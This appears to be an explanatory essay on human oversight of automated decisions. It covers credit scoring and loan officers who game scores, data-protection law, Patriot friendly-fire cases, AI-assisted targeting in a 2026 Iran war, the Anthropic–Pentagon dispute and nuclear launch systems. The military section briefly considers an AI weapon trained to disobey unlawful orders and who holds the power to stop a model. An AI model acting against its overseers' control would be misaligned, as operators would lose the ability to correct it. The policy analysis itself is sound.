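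Early evidence from small-business lending mostly supported Stein's theory. A 2005 study by Stein, Allen Berger and others found that, compared with small banks, large US banks lent to more distant firms, dealt with them more impersonally and were less willing to lend to firms without formal records. These findings fit the theory but don't prove it, because firms with poor records may prefer small banks for other reasons.

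If small lenders collect more soft information, as Stein's theory predicts, they should have used the slider more than large lenders did. Costello and colleagues found no difference. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the 428 companies had more than 1,300 separate offices that each made their own lending decisions. A large company organized this way doesn't have the tall hierarchy that Stein described. The sellers also had reasons other than lending to know their customers.

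A central model is like a superior who has never met the baker, so an officer whose bank follows the model strictly has little reason to visit borrowers. But software can also turn soft information into hard information by recording it in a form that others can use. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied an online lender to small businesses whose loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers left written comments on matters such as the firm's prospects, support from the owner's family, and the reasons for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem. They added more profit beyond the AI's recommendation when they used more soft information.

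A lender could train its next model on such comments and might then need the officers less. Someone would still have to write the comments, and that person might want the loan approved.

### Officers who bend the ratings

Loan officers are often paid more when they lend more, but the bank bears the loss if a borrower defaults. An officer paid this way has a reason to present borrowers as safer than they are. Chen and colleagues found that officers contributed less where their interests conflicted more with the lender's.

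Requiring officers to follow a model does not solve the problem if they also enter its data. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl showed this in 2013 with records from a large European bank. Its staff earned bonuses for loan volume, and a scoring system decided which loans they could make. When an application fell just short of the cut-off, officers tended to change the inputs and run the score again until it passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default. By changing the figures, officers had a good deal of real authority over decisions that the system formally made.

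Officers also leave some bad news out of the reports they write after making a loan. In 2010, Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank that regularly moved its officers from one set of borrowers to another. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news, some of which they had known before but withheld. They presumably did not want a successor to discover a problem missing from the file.

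The way loan officers are paid can even erode the knowledge that justifies having them. According to Costello and colleagues, Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David found that officers rewarded for bringing in new loans gave less attention to soft information and relied more on the scores. Defaults also rose. A bank with such a bonus scheme might conclude that its officers have no useful knowledge, when its bonuses discourage them from acquiring it.

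These studies support taking discretion away from officers whom the bank pays by volume, but they are weaker evidence against human judgement in general. The bank can change the bonus, rotate its staff, limit how often officers may resubmit an application, or have the software take income figures directly from an employer or another bank. It can also ask officers to think harder. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, who found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This is evidence that automation bias had been making lending decisions worse, and that the officers' own judgement could improve them.

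### What European law requires

Accuracy matters less in law. Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the Uber drivers relied, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions, including decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the borrower has explicitly consented.

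A bank that relies on one of those two exceptions must still let the applicant give their view, contest the decision and have a person review the case. So a bank can often refuse applicants automatically, as long as a person will reconsider if they object. In practice this is an override that starts with a complaint, so it helps only applicants who know about it and have the time to use it.

For years it was unclear, when a bank bought a credit score from another company, which of them had made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it disclosed only the general method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

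On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the borrower would be left without an explanation, because the bank would not know how the score worked and the credit agency would not have to tell her. The court in effect assigned responsibility to whoever had real authority over the decision, as the Amsterdam court had done in the Uber case. Its ruling also means that a bank can't make the whole process count as human by having a clerk sign whatever the score implies.

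The same court clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency thinks this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

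Lawmakers may loosen Article 22. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa, which disapproves. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the member states and Parliament agree, the existing article applies.

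The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make most significant decisions automatically, though stricter conditions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. A lender must tell the applicant about the decision and allow them to comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. The change may be smaller for lenders than for other businesses, because many lenders could already rely on the exception for contracts. For an applicant, the right to have a person reconsider a refusal is probably more useful than a ban with many exceptions, as long as the lender takes the review seriously.

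The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the people who build and run these models will have to ensure effective human oversight. The category excludes systems that detect fraud and those that assess loans to companies. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

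Credit models already in use may be exempt from the oversight requirement for much longer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) will apply the rules to high-risk systems in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A bank could therefore avoid the requirement by leaving an old model unchanged, which is an odd incentive because the old model may well be less accurate than its replacement.

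### Reasons without a person

American law gives borrowers who are refused credit a right to reasons, but not to human involvement in the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer must generally notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is acceptable, but saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not.

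Software can write these notices by working out which factors lowered an applicant's score most and selecting the matching reasons. The lender remains responsible for the accuracy of those reasons, which is harder to ensure with a complex model because several factors may combine to cause a refusal that none of them would have caused alone. A model that is easier to interpret makes this easier, and an AI system that can answer an applicant's questions about the decision might too, but a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help.

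Appeals are harder to automate in a way that satisfies everyone. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because her credit report includes a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The model may have assessed the report correctly, so a better model would not help her. She needs a way to challenge the data and a decision-maker willing to change the outcome. An AI agent could check the debt with the credit agency and run the application again, perhaps faster than an employee would. In many such disputes, that would be a better service than most borrowers get now.

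A better model would therefore reduce the number of people who need to appeal, but the reason for appeals would remain. Whether a person has to decide those appeals depends on the law and on what borrowers accept. In Europe and the UK, a person currently has to do so if the borrower asks.

### Keeping track of overrides

Bank regulators have had a different interest in human decisions, as evidence of how well a model works. In 2011 guidance, US regulators told banks to examine why staff overrode a model and to track how those decisions turned out. If staff overrode the model often, or if their changes kept improving the results, the bank probably needed to revise it. Guidance from 1997 had also covered overrides of credit scores, distinguishing between approving an applicant below the cut-off and refusing one above it.

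OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of America's national banks, announced on 17 April 2026 that the OCC and two other agencies had replaced the 2011 guidance. It also withdrew the 1997 document. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. It leaves out generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of them. A commentary in American Banker complains that, until then, bankers have to work out much of this for themselves.

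A sensible bank would keep tracking overrides even if no one required it, because they are the easiest way to find out whether its staff know anything useful that the model leaves out. Suppose underwriters approve 500 applicants whom the model would have refused, and those borrowers default no more often than others paying the same rate. The underwriters have then noticed something the model misses, and the bank should try to learn what it is.

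The bank learns much less from overrides in the other direction. If underwriters refuse 500 applicants whom the model would have approved, nobody finds out whether those people would have repaid, so the underwriters can keep believing they prevented 500 bad loans. Zalando solved a similar problem by blocking overrides at random. A lender could do the same by approving a small, random share of the applicants its underwriters refuse. It would lose some money on borrowers its staff were right to reject, but for small loans this would probably be a cheap way to find out whether the refusals are worth making.

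### One large loan

A bank can't learn much this way about its largest loans, because it makes so few of them. Suppose one bank lends $20,000 to each of 10,000 people and another lends the same total, $200 million, to a single company. Every borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting, and a default costs the bank half of the loan. Both banks expect to lose $2 million. If the small borrowers default independently, the first bank will almost certainly lose between about $1.6 million and $2.4 million. The second will probably lose nothing, but it has a 2% chance of losing $100 million.

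This also affects how much a bank should spend on a review. If a careful review lowers the probability of default by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves an average of $10 on a $20,000 loan and $100,000 on the $200 million loan. The bank can afford to have several experienced people spend weeks on the large loan even if they improve only slightly on the model's assessment, but has no reason to do the same for the small loan unless they improve on it a great deal.

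A better model weakens this reason for human review but doesn't remove it. Suppose the model lets the bank find companies with a 1% risk instead of 2%. The bank will suffer such a loss half as often, but the loss will still be $100 million. The bank must also decide whether it could survive that loss, which depends on its capital and other loans as well as on the borrower. Software can help with the calculation, but directors who would have to explain the loss to shareholders and regulators usually want to make the choice themselves.

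Changes to a credit model belong in the same category, even if each loan is small. The calculation for the 10,000 borrowers assumed that they default independently, which is no longer true when a faulty model makes the same mistake about all of them. If a bank lends $5 billion a year and a new model raises the default rate by one percentage point, the bank loses an extra $25 million on each year's lending. It may not notice for a year or more, since few borrowers default in the first months. This is a good reason to have people approve model changes, even at a bank where they never review ordinary loans.

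Of the three reasons for keeping people in lending, this one is most closely tied to controllability. The bank can stop making new loans at any time, but it can't easily get back money it has already paid out. It can still reduce the danger by testing a new model on a small share of applications first. For the $200 million loan, it can demand collateral or sell nine tenths of the loan to other lenders, which would cut the possible loss to $10 million. Regulators also cap how much a bank may lend to one borrower, relative to the bank's capital. Each of these measures makes a wrong decision less harmful and so weakens the case for having a committee decide.

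## Military command: air defence, targeting and nuclear launch

An armed force cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft, which is a reason for people to make decisions to use force. But a crew under missile attack may have less than a minute to respond, and the harm from hesitating can be just as irreversible. The balance between speed and irreversibility differs across air defence, targeting and nuclear launch.

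| Decision | Time available | Danger of waiting | Danger of acting wrongly | Usual human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting at an incoming missile | Seconds to a minute or so | The missile hits | Destroying a friendly or civilian aircraft | Sign-off, or an override in automatic mode |
| Bombing a building | Usually hours or more | The enemy uses it or moves out | Killing civilians | Sign-off |
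| Launching nuclear weapons | Minutes, if an attack seems to be under way | Losing weapons or leaders | Starting a nuclear war | A national leader decides and crews carry out the order |

### Why air defences have an automatic mode

A missile that flies just above the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 700 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives 40 seconds later. If the ship has to fire while the missile is still 15 kilometres away, the crew has about 18 seconds to identify it and shoot. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has less than two seconds for each.

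Navies and armies give some air defences an automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had studied the US Army's Patriot missile defence system since the late 1970s, explains how this works in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which the operator may have only a few seconds to do.

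Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to hit nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to meet friendly aircraft. Patriot guards lower and busier airspace, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army was so confident in the system that it cut crews' training and let their level of experience fall. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, with little effect.

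### Two friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry. It found many contributory factors, including these:

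- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.
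- The Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

Commanders then wanted a second check before each shot, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries, meaning only to prepare for a shot, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to the F-18 instead.

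An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the British case, however, US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### What a veto is worth in one minute

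Patriot's mistakes were extremely rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But it carried out only 11 engagements, nine of them against real ballistic missiles. The two mistakes were 18% of the total, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, false alarms can make up a large share of even a very reliable system's engagements.

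The type of alarm also mattered. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only target Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A crew that knew how rarely an anti-radiation missile alarm would be correct in this war would have had good reason to wait. The British inquiry found that waiting would probably have prevented the shooting, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

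The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had time to hold fire but almost no reason to. The aircraft's transponder was silent, the battery's radio link was poor, and the crew had been trained for years to trust the computer. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft. The crew had formal authority over the shot, but in practice the decision depended mostly on how the software classified the aircraft. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

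The veto is more useful if the crew can get information that the computer lacks. A working link to headquarters might have told them that a Tornado was due. Telling operators to be vigilant does very little in a job that the general who asked for Hawley's help described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Practising on false alarms does help. The Army added this to its training after 2003, although Hawley says it did not lengthen the training much.

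Human control can also be too strict. After the second incident, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control but accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic response. Hawley agrees, and warns that in such an attack, operators who trust the system too little can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much. The most valuable human decision may therefore be which mode to use. A commander can decide this in advance by comparing the expected numbers of enemy missiles and friendly aircraft. In 2003 the Army had a system set up for a mass attack, although friendly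 flights in the airspace outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

People also make this kind of mistake without an automatic mode. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's system showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members, already fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending as if to attack. Better automation might have saved the passengers. Identifying aircraft remains difficult. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets in March 2026.

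### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

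Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that the revision left this phrase as unclear as before. The US government considers the flexibility an advantage, and has argued in UN talks that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. This argument has some merit, because a commander who switches on an automatic gun for twenty minutes, over water she knows is clear of civilian traffic, may well exercise more judgment than a crew that approves a single shot on a computer's recommendation. But a standard this flexible is also easy to meet. Hawley says that air defence units had long worked under a similar requirement for "positive human control", and that people considered it met if there was a "warm body" at the console.

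The more concrete requirement in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the armed forces use it. Whether a weapon needs this review depends on what it does once an operator has activated it.

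| Weapon | What it does after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Supervised, for local defence against fast or massed attacks | Selects and attacks objects such as missiles, while an operator can intervene | Not required |
| Other weapons that select their own targets | Selects and attacks targets, with or without supervision | Required, except for some that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

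The second row covers the defence of crewed ships and bases and, since 2023, of drones and uncrewed vessels. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for other weapons if the military need is urgent.

The exemption makes sense for a gun that shoots at missiles a kilometre from a ship, because nobody could approve each shot in time. It doesn't cover weapons that select people as targets. But a weapon meant for missiles can still endanger people by mistake, as when Patriot's computer took the Tornado, with two people in it, for a missile. The exemption also relies on a supervisor being able to intervene, which is its weakest part. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have already left the operator with very little to do, and that this has quietly lowered the standard for what counts as human control.

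### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Armed forces have long delegated decisions about killing to human subordinates. Under what the US Army calls *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result she wants (the *commander's intent*) and lets them work out how to achieve it. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that a supply convoy can cross. If the convoy takes another route, the lieutenant should realize that the bridge no longer matters, even if nobody can reach headquarters. The Army's 2019 manual lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command.

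Some officers think commanders can delegate decisions to machines as they do to troops, at least for defence. Wired reported that in 2021 General John Murray, who then led the Army's modernization command, asked whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions about a swarm of drones, and whether a person needed to be involved in each one. A commander could instead give the machines a purpose, an area and a time limit, and take responsibility for the result as she would for a platoon's actions.

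General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. That objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. He also worried about creating robots that people wouldn't know how to control.

The F-18 incident illustrates the practical objection. A soldier told to bring a launcher to ready would probably have understood that the officer was preparing for a shot, not ordering one. The software could not take the officer's purpose into account, and treated the launcher's ready status as the last condition for firing. This objection is weaker than it was in 2003, because a current AI system can understand an ambiguous order and ask what the officer means, though there may be no time for an answer during a missile attack.

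Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not accountability, so they remain accountable whether they rely on a lieutenant or a machine. But a lieutenant is accountable too. She can refuse an unlawful order, and a court martial can punish her if she carries it out, which gives her a personal reason to object. A commander who delegates to software loses that safeguard. An AI could be trained to refuse unlawful orders, but then the armed forces would have to accept a weapon that sometimes disobeys, which they have so far shown little wish to do.

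### A thousand targets in a day

Air defence crews have so little time because attacking missiles move fast, but an armed force planning to bomb a building usually sets its own timetable. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the United States used software to shorten that timetable greatly.

The main program was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed the direction of attack and the weapon. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners can do this by clicking and dragging in a single program, in minutes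 instead of hours or days. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude worked alongside Maven to help identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks this pace gives operators far too little time to check that each target is legitimate.

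The average is a little misleading, because many people can work at once and can prepare targets before a war starts. If a careful check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 250 analysts. A force of this size could probably manage that, even though the work is skilled. Hurrying the review of a building that has stood in the same place for years is therefore largely a choice, though a careful check would be much harder for a mobile missile launcher that might drive away in ten minutes.

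There is little public evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and the current system is probably much better. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm to civilians. Recorded harm rose after the technology was introduced, but that doesn't show the software caused the increase, since the way a campaign is fought can change at the same time.

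### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. The school had once been part of a naval base, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show it had been walled off from the base since 2015 and had separate entrances by early 2016. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States at fault and suggested that planners had used outdated targeting data.

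People familiar with the strike disagree about how far AI contributed.

| Explanation | Who gives it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Human error with old data | Officials and other sources quoted by The New York Times and Semafor | The target record was apparently about ten years out of date |
| Too much reliance on AI, and ignored warnings | US officials cited in other press reports, according to O'Connor | The pace of the strikes and the short time for review |
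| No fault in the software | Palantir | The company says there is no evidence that its software was to blame |

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) includes Palantir's denial. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

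These explanations are largely compatible. If someone recorded the school as part of a naval base years ago, Maven could have worked as designed and still passed on the mistake. Speed then made it less likely that anyone would notice. Human sign-off would have helped only if the reviewer checked a source other than the old record. Semafor found that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But public sources showed a school there, and comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed the walls.

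Software could make that comparison for every target on a list. The military may have automated the wrong part of the work, speeding up the choice of targets but not the search for reasons not to strike them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also thinks that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

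According to KEYT, analysts normally review all the intelligence soon after a strike like the one at Minab, but nobody had ordered such a review by early July. The Pentagon opened a separate investigation in March and interviewed service members. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Until it does, it would be wrong to treat Minab as proof either that AI targeting kills more civilians or that the software was harmless.

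### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the US military was using Claude in Iran, it was in a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the model. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a company out of defence work. Futurism noted that the military still kept using Claude during the offensive.

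Amodei said publicly in February 2026 that he refused autonomous weapons mainly because current AI was not reliable enough. A better model could therefore remove the objection, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His objection to mass surveillance was different, because a more accurate system would make it easier to watch everyone.

The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's terms made little practical difference to either side. But the two sides were also arguing about who sets the limits. The government argues that an elected government, bound by law, should decide how to use its weapons, and that a private company should not have a say in the middle of a war. Anthropic could reply that the law leaves much undecided. Directive 3000.09 permits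 autonomous weapons that pass a review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

Each side has won one case so far, because the government made its two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

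The majority's argument raises a problem for controllability. A supplier that can change or withdraw a model has something close to the authority to stop it. A safety engineer would normally welcome that, but a general might reasonably fear it, because the armed forces want to be the only ones who can stop their systems.

### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. The Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation after shooting down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) opens with this episode.

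The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He could not launch anything himself. He knew that Oko was new, and he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, and about twenty minutes later it was clear that he had been right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

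Petrov faced the same problem as the Patriot crews, but his alarm was much less likely to be real. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights. Even if it never misses an attack, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few missiles as Petrov's system reported, but half of all false alarms would show that few. The chance that his alarm was real then falls to about 1 in 5,000. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would have favoured doubting the satellite.

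Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences. That was true in 1983. An AI of 2026 could work out that a real first strike would be unlikely to use only five missiles, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened officer. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He also said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. If one of them had been on duty, he might have decided differently.

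Nobody can test how an AI would perform in a real nuclear attack, because there are no records of one to test it on. A model that handles 10,000 simulated warnings perfectly may fail on the first real one because of something the simulations left out. Oko's designers, for example, didn't account for the combination of sunlight and cloud that caused its false alarm in 1983. People may fail for the same reason, but they are less likely to all fail in the same way.

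### Perimeter: an automatic system with people in it

The Soviet Union came closer than any other country is known to have come to automating nuclear retaliation. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could give an order. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", was meant to make sure that the Soviet Union would hit back anyway. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on the system, describes roughly the following steps:

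1. In a crisis, the leadership gives permission in advance by switching the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checks whether it can still reach the high command.
3. If there have been explosions and the high command is silent, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. If these officers go ahead, special rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

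Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter with no people in the third step and rejected it. The system went on duty in 1985. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed, but its present form is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it still includes the officers.

Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, the Soviet Union's partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, argued that it made war less likely because it could give the country's leader more time to decide whether to launch. A leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has to decide within minutes whether a warning is real. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to see whether the missiles land.

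The argument has some force, but it depends on the sensors being reliable and on the duty officers contributing something the system does not. The officers would be alone underground, cut off from headquarters, with signs of nuclear explosions above them. Few situations seem more likely to make people trust the system. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it did nothing to deter an American attack.

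### What governments have put in writing

US law gives AI no role in ordering a nuclear launch. Only the president can order one, and no other official has to agree. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act, under which AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. The statement is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have denied funding to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress didn't pass it.

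The public commitments also differ in which decisions they cover.

| Commitment | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Written national pledges |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A sentence in the White House's written account of their meeting |
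| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | Spoken; in no written statement released after the talks |

The word "informing" in the 2022 pledges covers early warning, which was Petrov's job. The statement agreed by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024 omits that word. A country could therefore keep the Lima promise while letting software decide whether an attack is under way and presenting the result to its leader as fact. The leader would still make the final decision, but would have very little basis for disagreeing with the software.

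The 2026 talks in Shenzhen produced even less in writing. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Donald Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement included this. Taken literally, Bessent's version would be a much bigger promise than the one made in Lima, because it would also cover air defence and targeting. But it would still allow nearly everything the two armed forces do now, since a person who switches on an automatic gun is involved in what it does.

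### Why rivals have kept the nuclear decision

No nuclear power is known to have handed the launch decision to software, even though these states distrust one another and can't inspect one another's command systems. The same states handed air-defence decisions to software decades ago. Their written promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch are too weak to explain the difference, and most of the restraint came before those promises.

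A better explanation is that automation helps a country much less in a nuclear launch than in air defence. A ship that fires ten seconds too late may sink. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and a country with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate even if its leader waits for the explosions. Deciding in one minute instead of ten would save some land-based missiles at most, and automating the decision would increase the danger of starting a nuclear war by mistake, in which the country would suffer along with its enemy. A rival's decision to automate would not make these risks more worthwhile.

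Leaders also have personal reasons to keep the decision. The power to launch nuclear weapons is probably the greatest any of them holds, and few would share it with a general, let alone a program. The Soviet leadership wanted protection against a sudden American strike but also wanted to be sure that nobody could launch without its permission, and Perimeter's first step gave it both.

Some strategists think these conditions are changing. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving the president too little time, and that the United States might need an automated response of its own. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted AI almost everywhere in the armed forces except nuclear command. A country could also respond to shorter warning times by putting more of its weapons on submarines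 or protecting its communications, which would give its leader more time without automating the decision.

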